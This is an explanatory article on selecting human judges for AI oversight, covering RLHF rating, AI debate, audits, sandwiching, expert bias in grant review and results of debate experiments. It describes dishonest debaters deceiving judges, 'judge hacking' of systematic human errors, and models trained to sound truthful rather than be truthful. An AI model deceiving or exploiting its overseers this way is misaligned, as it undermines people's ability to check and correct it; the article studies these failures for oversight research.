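# Choosing Human Judges for AI Oversight: Expertise, Impartiality and Legitimacy

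## What do human judges do in AI oversight, and what is wanted of them?

AI oversight means checking what AI systems produce and do, and correcting them when they go wrong. Software does much of the checking, but many schemes still depend at some point on a human judge, who decides which of two answers is better, which side of an argument is right, or whether a company's account of its own safety is sound. Choosing a judge is difficult because people who know a subject well often have a position or a stake in it, while people without a stake may be unable to tell a correct answer from one that only sounds correct. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses the trial lawyers' maxim "The case is won or lost in jury selection" as its epigraph.

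### Rating, debate and audit

In a rating scheme, people compare answers from an AI model and the developer trains the model on their choices. For example, someone might see two replies to the same medical question and mark the better one. The usual version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the developer first uses the human choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. The reward model then scores the main model's output during training. Roughly 50,000 people held around 133 million exchanges with models on the human feedback platforms of one developer, Anthropic, between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

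A model that learns from ratings learns what its judges approve of. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if judges cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models to sound truthful whether or not they are. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, gives the example in its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, of a model writing code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems that do safety research, where human approval of a hard-to-check result does not indicate that it is correct.

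Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way round this. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. One side's gain is the other's loss, so in training each system learns only to win. In their example, the systems debate where to go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point still in dispute, not weigh up everything about Alaska and Bali. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues say experiments are needed to find out whether this is true in any particular setting.

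They also gave a mathematical reason why a judge of modest ability might be enough. They modelled the human as a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. If H has to answer alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If an AI system may supply a supporting argument x for H to check, the class becomes NP, and the test is whether some x exists for which H(q, x) = 1. If an opponent may then reply with any y, the first system wins only if it has an x that H accepts whatever the reply, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further turn adds another quantifier. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate between perfect players reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

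A debate about counting primes shows how little the judge then has to do. One debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below some enormous number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for one of the halves must be false too, and her opponent, Bob, points to that half. Alice splits that half and Bob points again, until a single number remains. The judge has to do some addition and subtraction, then test whether that number is prime. The argument depends on the judge getting this last step right. People make systematic errors, which recur in the same direction, and a debater who has learned them can steer the debate towards them, a failure known as judge hacking.

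Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears one adviser argue for one answer. Michael and colleagues assigned their adviser the correct answer in half the sessions and the wrong one in the rest, and let the judge ask questions. They meant the sessions with an openly dishonest adviser to make consultancy a worst case of RLHF. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) object that forcing an adviser to defend an answer other than its own can make consultancy look weaker than it is. In their version, open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it reached itself.

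In an audit, outsiders examine a system or a company and report what they find. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that section with access to unpublished material from Anthropic, and found in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also ran a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Audits can also be much smaller. UK AISI expects people to check individual actions that automated filters have flagged as suspicious, often in code they have never seen, and worries that auditors who see almost only harmless cases will stop paying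 attention.

### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Debate is one of the scalable oversight methods, which let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not check unaided. These methods are hard to test when nobody can check the answers. Sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids this problem by testing non-experts on questions to which experts know the answers. The model's ability lies between that of the two groups, hence the name. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who only mark the result at the end. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) repeat Cotra's example, in which people with no clinical training try to make a language model give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting a clinician or a medical text.

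Bowman and colleagues then ran a simplified trial that used an answer key instead of experts. Participants chatted with an unreliable model about specialised exam questions, or about short stories they had no time to read in full. With the model's help they beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points, and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The researchers excluded one of the five participants' results on each task. The person excluded on the exam questions had scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the others, and so was hardly a non-expert. Researchers can fail to notice expertise among the participants in such tests. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic work. They found that the human evaluators had known things the models did not and that this had probably contributed to the good results, but this advantage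 will shrink as models improve.

Sandwiching tests little beyond what people can do without expertise. Bowman and colleagues assume that both the experts and the non-experts act in good faith, so the design doesn't account for experts with a financial interest or lay judges with a grudge, and a real scheme has to deal with both.

### Five qualities, and a disputed drug

Suppose two AI systems disagree about whether a common arthritis drug raises the risk of heart attack. Three people might settle the question: a cardiologist who has run trials of the drug, a biologist from another field who reads statistics well, and a member of the public picked at random.

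The cardiologist has the most expertise, meaning knowledge that lets a judge tell correct answers from incorrect ones in a field without help. A cardiologist might know that one of the trials followed its patients too briefly to detect heart attacks. The biologist would probably miss that, but would notice a misused statistic. The member of the public would likely miss both, though anyone can check whether a sentence quoted from a study is in it.

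Impartiality is the absence of any belief, interest or tie that pulls a judge's verdicts towards one side whatever the evidence. The cardiologist may be the least impartial of the three, for example if they have taken fees from the manufacturer or spent years publishing warnings against the drug. The biologist has probably never thought about the drug. The member of the public is harder to place, since they may take the drug themselves or distrust drug companies in general. Lay people do hold firm views on medical questions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) recruited one group of lay judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and another with sceptical views.

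A judge should also resist unsound persuasion and stay open to sound argument. These aims conflict, because a person who is hard to fool may be hard to persuade of anything. Persuadability is how readily a judge's verdict shifts in response to argument, whether good or bad. A cardiologist with a settled view might be hard to persuade with either kind, and the member of the public easy to persuade with both. The biologist may do best because they are used to arguments about method, but could fall for a plausible story about how the drug acts on the heart. Elasky and colleagues saw something like the desired behaviour in AI judges, which benefited from a critic's objection when they treated it as a claim to verify, but not when they treated it as testimony to summarise.

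Perceived neutrality is how impartial other people believe the judge to be, which can differ from how impartial the judge actually is. Patients may think a cardiologist who once took the manufacturer's money is biased, even if the cardiologist would readily rule against the company. A biologist who privately dislikes the company, on the other hand, looks impartial to them.

A judge has legitimacy when people accept the judge's right to decide, even if they dislike the verdict. Doctors might accept the cardiologist's ruling and ignore one from a stranger picked at random, while patients might prefer someone like themselves. The biologist might have the weakest claim of the three, lacking both the cardiologist's credential and the standing of an ordinary citizen.

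Oversight schemes differ in how much they need each quality. In a rating scheme, nobody outside the company knows who marked a particular pair of answers, so perceived neutrality hardly matters for individual ratings. It matters more for an audit, which fails if nobody believes it, even if its findings are right. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes how one team builds automated evaluators from expert judgment. The team treats domain knowledge as necessary but not sufficient. It prefers people whose work regularly exposes their conclusions to challenge, and gives every candidate practice cases, some ambiguous, to see how thoroughly they reason. It also requires credibility across perspectives, which is close to perceived neutrality.

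### Debate as an amplifier of its judge

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) asked whether people are good enough to judge debates between AI systems. They argued that debate amplifies the judge's strengths and weaknesses. A strong judge can follow an argument they could never have thought of, and check it for consistency and against known facts. If a judge can check facts but does not know where to look, the honest debater can tell them. Even a biased judge may reach fair verdicts if they are willing to adjust once a debater exposes the bias. But a judge who likes having their prejudices confirmed will reward the debater who confirms them, and training will then produce systems that are good at confirming prejudices.

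From this they conjectured that debate would work above some threshold of judge ability and fail below it. They called this model "only intuition" and said it could be wrong if the region between success and failure were very wide, or if the threshold varied so much between questions that even quite strong judges fell short on many of them. They did not know whether people are above or below this threshold.

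Later experiments with AI judges do not fit a single cut-off very well. Elasky and colleagues tried five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, on coding problems and logic puzzles, and debate beat consultancy in three of them. The judge's ability did not predict which three. A judge model that could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles gained from debate, while one that could solve 52% of the coding problems did not. The better predictor was whether the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could. However, the study covered only five pairings on two kinds of task, and the most capable pairings were also the ones that gained. Kenton and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, weakened an AI judge and found that it benefited more from extra turns in the debate. With an extra rebuttal, it led to nearly the same accuracy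 as the normal judge without one. So a judge's distance from the debaters and its habit of checking may matter more than its ability, at least among models.

Irving and Askell had little data of their own. In one informal trial, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated a question in the field, and the layperson judging them believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater never noticed. In a second debate, they let judges ask questions throughout, and every judge picked the honest side.

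They mostly raised questions. They asked how well an untrained person picked at random does, and whether anyone can tell good judges from bad ones, perhaps by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, people given more time, or experts. They warned that any such filter needs watching in case it biases the choice of judges. They also asked whether skill at judging carries over from one field to another, as it must if debate is to settle questions with no known answer. Other questions were whether practice or formal training in argument helps, which kinds of question people answer best, whether limits on what debaters may say would make judging easier, and whether several people judge better than one.

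Irving and Askell modeled this research on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals and improved with practice. They hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way. They did not expect these to be subject experts, since expertise in a field may be quite different from skill at judging a debate. They noted that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts, although there is also evidence that expertise reduces bias. They could not rule out needing tens of thousands of people for tens of millions of short interactions, and Anthropic's feedback platforms alone have since handled more exchanges than that.

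### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a more recent survey from UK AISI, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), including Irving, argue that human judgements enter at every stage of making an AI system behave as people want, from the choice of training data to the final audit, and that researchers have barely examined them. They name five bottlenecks in human supervision: judgement is biased and shifts with context; people hold different values and dispute them; supervisors have limited attention and can get through only so many cases; they have a limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise; and they can verify only as much as their expertise allows.

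The drug dispute could involve all of these difficulties. A judge's estimate of the risk may depend on which figure they heard first. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (2026), a workshop proposal by some of the same researchers, lists this effect, called anchoring, among the distortions in human feedback. Two judges who agree on the risk may disagree about how much pain relief would justify it. Nobody has time to read every trial report. To work out whether the drug caused a given heart attack, a judge has to ask what would have happened to the patient without it. And a judge who does not know how long a trial must run to detect heart attacks cannot verify a claim that depends on knowing this. A more expert judge helps most with the last of these difficulties. The cardiologist still has to decide how much pain relief is worth, and brings a history with the drug to that decision.

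## Why might the people who know most also be the most biased?

The cardiologist in the arthritis example learned about the drug by running trials of it. Those years of work also brought colleagues, a reputation and perhaps fees from the manufacturer, any of which might affect the cardiologist's judgment of the drug.

### How experts acquire a stake

One cause is that many fields are small. According to *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018), scientists often work on narrow topics in small, close-knit groups, so the people best qualified to review a piece of work are usually its authors' peers. For example, few people have run trials of any one drug, and most of them will know one another as co-authors, former students or rivals.

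An expert may also have built a career on one answer. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, the working draft of a study of medical research grants, Li (2013) points out that reviewers chose their specialities and then spent years training and setting up laboratories in them. She quotes a reviewer who worked on neurotoxicology and admitted thinking that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science". A cardiologist with no financial stake who has warned against the drug for ten years would still lose standing if it turned out to be safe.

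Sometimes the party being judged employs or pays the expert. *Bias in Expert Product Reviews*, by Vollaard and van Ours, describes a long-running product test in the food service industry whose expert reviewer was affiliated with one of the producers. Only insiders knew of the affiliation. An expert's opinion may also drift towards the side that hired them, an effect known as adversarial allegiance.

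A researcher's stake in a method is harder to spot. Someone who has always used one kind of trial has a reason to think well of other people's trials of that kind. Preferences about method also overlap with personal ties. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite an analysis of millions of biomedical papers in which similar preferences about method best predicted who worked with whom.

### Bias, belief, interest and affiliation

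These causes don't always produce bias. A judge is biased if their verdicts tend to miss the truth in one direction. Suppose the cardiologist believes the drug is dangerous because the trials point that way, and would reconsider if a good trial pointed the other way. That belief is part of their expertise, but it becomes a bias if it pulls their verdicts the same way whatever the evidence.

An interest is something the judge stands to gain or lose from the verdict, and an affiliation is a tie to a person or organisation. The cardiologist might own shares in the manufacturer and still rule fairly, or might have worked there twenty years ago and have nothing to gain from it now. Conflict-of-interest rules mostly cover affiliations because, unlike biases, they appear on a CV.

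Researchers have to infer bias from many verdicts, and even a consistent pattern of favourable ones can have another explanation. Li notes that reviewers can vouch more confidently for work they know well. If a committee hears confident support for one project and hesitant support for an equally good one, it may fund only the familiar project, even though no committee member is biased.

### Bias and noise in a group of judges

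A simple model shows when a biased expert is still the better judge. Suppose several judges score an answer whose true quality is q. Judge i gives the score

s_i = q + b + e_i

where b is a bias that the whole group shares and e_i is the judge's private noise, which averages zero and has standard deviation σ. If the judges' private errors are independent, they partly cancel when someone takes the mean of n scores, and the variance that remains is σ²/n. The shared bias doesn't cancel at all. The expected squared error of the mean is therefore

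b² + σ²/n

If experts have a bias of b = 0.8 and noise of σ = 1, and lay judges have no bias but twice the noise (σ = 2), then a single expert has an expected squared error of 0.64 + 1 = 1.64, and a single lay judge has 4. The table gives the error for larger groups, and its last column assumes that the lay judges share the experts' bias.

| Judges in the group | Experts (b = 0.8, σ = 1) | Unbiased lay judges (b = 0, σ = 2) | Lay judges with the same bias (b = 0.8, σ = 2) |
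|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 4.00 | 4.64 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 2.00 | 2.64 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.33 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.68 |

The experts are more accurate than the unbiased lay judges in groups of up to four, and less accurate in groups of five or more. The experts' error never falls below 0.64, however large the group, whereas the unbiased lay judges' error shrinks towards zero as their group grows. If the lay judges share the experts' bias, the experts are more accurate at every group size. If the lay judges had a smaller bias of 0.5, they would become more accurate than the experts at eight judges, and with a bias of 0.7 they would need twenty-one.

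Lay judges can also share errors that vary from question to question. They may all have seen the same news story about the drug, or all trust the more fluent speaker. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which never falls below ρσ². With σ = 2, a correlation of only 0.16 leaves an error of at least 0.64 however large the group, as much as the experts' bias does. The case for lay judges therefore depends on their errors being close to independent. Even judges who have never met can make correlated errors, so someone has to measure the correlation on questions with known answers.

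Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, argues that shared training and conventions lead reviewers in mature fields to similar judgments, while near the edge of current knowledge, small differences in training matter more and well-qualified reviewers notice different things. If so, adding experts to a panel helps least on the questions where their field is most settled.

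### Expertise and bias in NIH grant review

Applying the model to real judges requires a measure of true quality, which most decisions don't provide. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), the published version of the grant study, compares the decisions of reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with the later success of the research they judged. Committees of working scientists score the applications, and NIH funds applications almost entirely in order of score. The 2013 draft, which describes the method in detail, covers 93,558 applications for the agency's main research grant between 1992 and 2005, about a quarter of which were funded.

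Li needed a measure of quality that also worked for rejected applications. Applicants for this grant have often nearly finished the research they describe, and tend to publish it whether or not they get the money. She used the wording of each application's title to find papers by the same applicant on the same topic, published no more than a year after the review. The grant was unlikely to have paid for papers that appeared so soon. She then measured the application's quality by the number of citations these papers later received.

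Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But good scientists attract more citations, so closeness may simply reflect quality. To separate the two, Li used the difference between permanent and temporary committee members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and write most of the initial assessments, while temporary members come in as needed and have less influence. The two groups have similar scientific records, and often the same people serve in both roles at different times. Li compared applicants considered at the same meeting and cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent members. Applicants cited by more permanent members were close to a larger number of influential reviewers, but were otherwise much like the others.

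She could then separate bias from expertise. Leaving out the control variables, her equation is

D = a₀ + a₁R + a₂(R × Q) + a₃Q

where D is the funding decision, Q is quality and R is closeness to permanent members. If reviewers favour their own area regardless of merit, closeness helps good and bad applications equally, which makes a₁ positive. If reviewers judge work in their own area more accurately, quality makes more difference to an application when a close reviewer is present, which makes a₂ positive. An applicant with a poor proposal may even do worse with a close reviewer, who can see what is wrong with it.

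Li found both bias and expertise. In the draft, each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. Bias accounted for 0.5 of those 0.7 points, about as much as an increase in quality of a quarter of a standard deviation would add. Committees were also over 50% more responsive to the quality of applications from people whose work a permanent member had cited.

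To find out whether bias or expertise had the larger effect, Li recalculated the decisions as if the permanent members had been strangers to every applicant, which removed both their bias and their extra knowledge. About 2,500 applications changed status, and the projects that would then have been funded produced 2 to 3% fewer citations and publications than the ones NIH did fund. The benefits of expertise therefore slightly outweighed the harm from bias. Li was more cautious in 2017, writing that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. The published estimate of the advantage from each close permanent member is also smaller than the draft's, with a relative increase of 2.2%, according to Teplitskiy and colleagues, instead of 3.1%.

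Citations are an imperfect measure. Scientists may cite famous colleagues because they are famous, which would make favouritism towards those colleagues look justified. The recalculation is also a simulation, since no committee of outsiders reviewed these applications.

Li also models the problem as one of communication, in which a reviewer advises a committee that cannot check the advice. For work in their own area, the reviewer gains an extra payoff B if the committee funds it, and so recommends some projects that fall short of the committee's standard by up to B. While B is small, the committee does best to follow the advice, because the reviewer's knowledge is worth the occasional undeserving grant. Beyond a certain size of B, the committee ignores even accurate advice, and losing the reviewer's knowledge in this way can be the greatest harm the bias does.

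### Experts who are harsher on their own field

Experts aren't always kind to work like their own. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues altered a real grant competition at a US medical school so that they could assign evaluators at random. They recruited 142 researchers from the school, some of whom had published on the diseases in question while others had no connection with them. Each scored 15 of the 150 proposals, for a total of 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. The evaluators worked alone, without knowing who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues measured how close each proposal was to the evaluator's own work by comparing its subject keywords with those of the evaluator's papers.

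Closer evaluators gave lower scores. In the strictest analysis, which controls for how generous each evaluator was and how strong each proposal was, the most distant evaluators scored 0.86 points higher than the closest on a ten-point scale. This is a large effect, about half the standard deviation of 1.7 that remained in the scores after the same controls.

Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators' scores fell steadily as proposals got closer to their own expertise. They think experts notice more about a proposal, and that most of what they notice and others miss is faults. Rivalry is another possible explanation, since an expert could mark down a competitor to protect their own funding, but scores did not drop suddenly among the very closest pairs, and the pattern was much the same for junior and senior evaluators.

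If that is right, the outsiders may be the biased ones. They may have scored too generously, and the study had no measure of true quality to check this against. Scores varied by about the same amount at every distance, which doesn't fit the usual assumption that expertise mainly reduces σ. However, all the evaluators were accomplished medical researchers, with an average of 101 publications, and lay judges could well be noisier.

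The researchers also ranked the 150 proposals using only the closest experts' scores. On average, a proposal's position differed by about 32 places from its position in the ranking by all the evaluators. When the researchers removed the quirks of individual experts, the two rankings moved further apart, but only for the better proposals. They think this suggests that close experts can tell good proposals from very good ones where others can't, and they doubt that averaging many less expert opinions would make up for a lack of close expertise.

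Evaluators at every distance marked down the most novel proposals. If this was a mistake, close and distant evaluators shared it, like the bias in the last column of the table, so adding more evaluators would not have corrected it. The researchers could not rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

Li's NIH reviewers favoured work close to their own, while the evaluators in Boudreau and colleagues' study scored such work harshly. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that the settings may explain the difference, because NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss the applications together. Gallo (2016) also found that more expert reviewers of funding applications tended to score more harshly, but the seniority of both applicants and reviewers also mattered.

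For finished papers, the evidence points to favouritism. Teplitskiy and colleagues studied the reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts at *PLOS ONE*, a journal that tells its reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid. They measured closeness by counting the steps between reviewer and author in a network of co-authors. Scores rose by about 0.11 points, on a scale from 1 to 4, with each step closer. Co-authors of an author's co-authors gave higher scores than more distant reviewers, although neither group had much to gain from favouring the author. The researchers therefore doubt that nepotism is the main cause. They think scientists who are close in the network tend to belong to the same school of thought and approve of work that shares its assumptions. The study can't show whether the close reviewers were too lenient or the distant ones too severe.

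The effect of either tendency depends on the judge's task. An expert who takes a point off everything in their own field will distort a competition between several fields. If the same expert judges a debate between two answers to one question, the severity applies to both answers and cancels out. Loyalty to a school of thought can still distort that debate if the answers come from rival schools.

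### What recusal gains and loses

NIH's recusal rule bars an applicant's co-authors, advisers, students and colleagues from discussing the application or voting on it. The rule does not cover reviewers who have only cited the applicant. Li therefore measured the bias that remained after people with stronger ties were excluded, so her result provides little evidence about whether NIH should let co-authors take part.

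Recusal removes the people with the most obvious reason to favour one side. It may also encourage outsiders to take part. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li worries that students from minorities or rural institutions may never enter a field that looks like a club. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, Love reports Li's point that scientists who expect bias against their field may put less effort into their research and applications. A comparison of funded projects can't measure these effects because it leaves out research that nobody proposed.

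Recusal loses knowledge. The American Economic Association estimates that the average quality of funded projects would fall by around 3% if NIH also excluded closely linked reviewers. The bias-and-noise model suggests that the loss depends on how many judges decide each question. Suppose a rule replaces an expert who has bias b = 0.8 and noise σ = 1 with someone unbiased. If that person judges alone, the verdict becomes more accurate only if their σ is below about 1.28. If the rule replaces a whole group of four such experts, the replacements can each have a σ of up to about 1.9, and in a group of ten up to about 2.7. Recusal therefore does the least harm when many judges decide each question and the most when only one or two do, as in an audit that only a handful of people are qualified to carry out.

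Teplitskiy and colleagues found favouritism well beyond the ties that recusal rules usually cover, so excluding only the closest reviewers would leave much of it in place. But excluding a whole school of thought would leave the decision to its rivals or to people who don't know the subject. Teplitskiy and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers from different professional networks instead. In the model, if half the experts on a panel have a bias of +0.8 and half of −0.8, the average bias is zero and the panel keeps the experts' low noise. Even if one school is right and the other is off by 0.8, the average is off by only 0.4, which adds 0.16 to the squared error, compared with 0.64 for a panel drawn entirely from the wrong school. However, the panel's organisers have to know what the schools are, and mixing them doesn't reduce a bias that every school shares.

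Boudreau and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to keep the experts closest to the topic and correct their scores for each person's usual severity and distance from it. This only works if each judge has scored enough cases to estimate their usual severity, which is easy to arrange in a rating scheme but not when an auditor examines one company once a year.

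## How accurate are non-expert judges in debate experiments?

The case for debate when a rule excludes experts is that two opposing debaters can tell a less knowledgeable judge enough to get the answer right. In experiments where guessing would be right half the time, human judges have picked the right answer in anywhere from 58% to 88% of debates. Accuracy was highest when judges lacked only a text that the debaters could quote to them. Judges who did not understand the subject have done worse, though fewer experiments have tested them.

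### Physics debates at OpenAI

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debate experiments that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require little mathematics but a good grasp of the concepts. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. People stood in for the AI debaters, with one honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

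At first the debaters wrote freely, in turns of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to have crowdworkers judge the transcripts. It worried that crowdworkers would rush, so it switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very capable and motivated judges spent about an hour on one. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or reply with another question, and judges lost track of unanswered objections. The team then gave up statistical comparisons and worked on the rules instead, mostly with its own members taking part, so its main results are descriptions of how debates fail.

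The first change was to make the debaters settle on one disputed sub-claim in each round, as in the debate about counting primes, so that the judge only had to rule on the last and narrowest claim. This exposed a problem with ambiguous language. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases and so water spills over the side. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, whose displacement does increase, or the ice and the air together, whose displacement doesn't. The dishonest debater could claim to have meant the ice alone when the honest debater denied that the displacement increased, then switch to the ice and the air when the honest debater denied that water would spill. Neither meaning makes both steps of the argument true, but this was hard to explain in 250 characters to someone new to the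 subject.

The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, before the opponent knew which step would be attacked, and may show the judge the answer. The copy must choose a meaning for "the iceberg", and the honest debater then attacks whichever step that meaning makes false. If several copies give different answers, the judge can see the contradiction. In the mathematical model of debate, cross-examination raises the limit on what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Human debaters have no copies, so they must approximate the rule, for instance by replaying the debate from the earlier point. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples.

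An honest debater may recognize that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the flaw. Barnes once argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. The dishonest argument used Bernoulli's principle, and she was fairly sure it was wrong because its conclusion would have allowed a perpetual motion machine. But she could not identify the faulty step.

The debate about primes can fail in the same way. In the original version, Bob always knew which half of the range contained Alice's false count. Suppose instead that both debaters know the true total but can count exactly only in short ranges and have to estimate in longer ones. Alice claims k primes too many and spreads the excess evenly over the two halves. Bob cannot tell where the errors are, so he picks a half at random, and it contains only about half of the excess. After m rounds, the remaining excess is about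 k/2^m. If k is 1,000 and it takes 20 halvings to reach a range short enough to count, the expected excess in that range is 1,000/2^20, or about 0.001. The judge checks Alice's last claim, almost certainly finds it correct, and rules for her. An expert judge who followed the same rules would do no better, because the last claim is correct.

Theorists have since tried to reduce the risk from arguments too complicated for the judge to evaluate. Elasky and colleagues cite one such proposal, prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues made in 2025. Most experimenters with human judges instead moved on to questions that a quotation could help settle.

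### Debates about short stories

The next experiments all used QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three snippets from the story. The writers earned a bigger bonus for convincing a judge of a wrong answer than of a right one.

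The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had passed a reading test. They had 90 seconds to look through a story of about 5,000 words. For each question, a worker saw the story alone, the story with the snippets, or the story with the snippets and both arguments. Three workers judged each question under each condition. The released data contain more than 13,000 judgments on 1,472 questions.

The arguments did not make the workers more accurate. With the story alone, their accuracy was 63% to 70%, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. Adding the snippets raised it to between 72% and 74%, and accuracy was 68% to 72% when workers saw the arguments as well. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey had ignored the arguments because they did not trust them, and those workers were neither more nor less accurate than the rest.

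One possible reason for the failure was that the writers never replied to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot, gave them up to five minutes for each judgment and let them abstain. Judges who read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% for judges who saw only the story and the snippets. The researchers then changed the incentives so that abstaining was the better choice unless a judge was at least 75% sure. Judges then gave 4.9 right answers for every wrong one, with or without the arguments.

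Later experimenters got better results from debate, but they also changed the task. Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, though debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates between people, and in 74% of 96 consultancies with a human adviser (p = 0.04). The researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. The comparison was not fully controlled, because the researchers added consultancy partway through and the group of participants changed over the months.

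The judges decided when to stop, and received a score of

S = log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they had asked for another round. A judge who stops immediately and gives each answer 50% scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in the human debates and −1.24 in the human consultancies, so the average consultancy judge would have done better to stop at once and call the odds even. The formula punishes confident mistakes heavily, with a score of about −4.3 for giving the right answer only 5%. Dishonest human advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time.

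Michael and colleagues also read the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict. In 46% of the failed debates the honest debater had left out important evidence, in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round. Some debates failed for more than one reason. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the dishonest adviser to reveal the key passage. In a debate, an opponent would have had a strong reason to quote it.

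When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new material per round as people did, and it was so unconvincing when it lied that judges did better with a dishonest AI adviser (87%) than with an honest one (74%).

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) soon got a different result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using AI debaters optimised to persuade. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one it rated most likely to convince. The researchers recruited and trained 30 paid annotators as judges, then kept 21 based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their choices. In a test phase of 953 judgments, the judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78%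 after a consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

A common way to express such a gain is the share of the gap between an unaided judge and an expert that the method closes:

(accuracy with debate − accuracy alone) / (expert accuracy − accuracy alone)

The expert here is just someone who has read the story. In earlier work, readers with access to the text scored 89% on hard QuALITY questions. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges who hadn't read the story from 60% to 88%, closing 97% of the gap. The true share is probably lower, because Khan and colleagues used only the clearest questions, on which readers would likely score above 89%. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%, closing about 62% of the gap to an AI judge that could read the story, which scored 92.5%.

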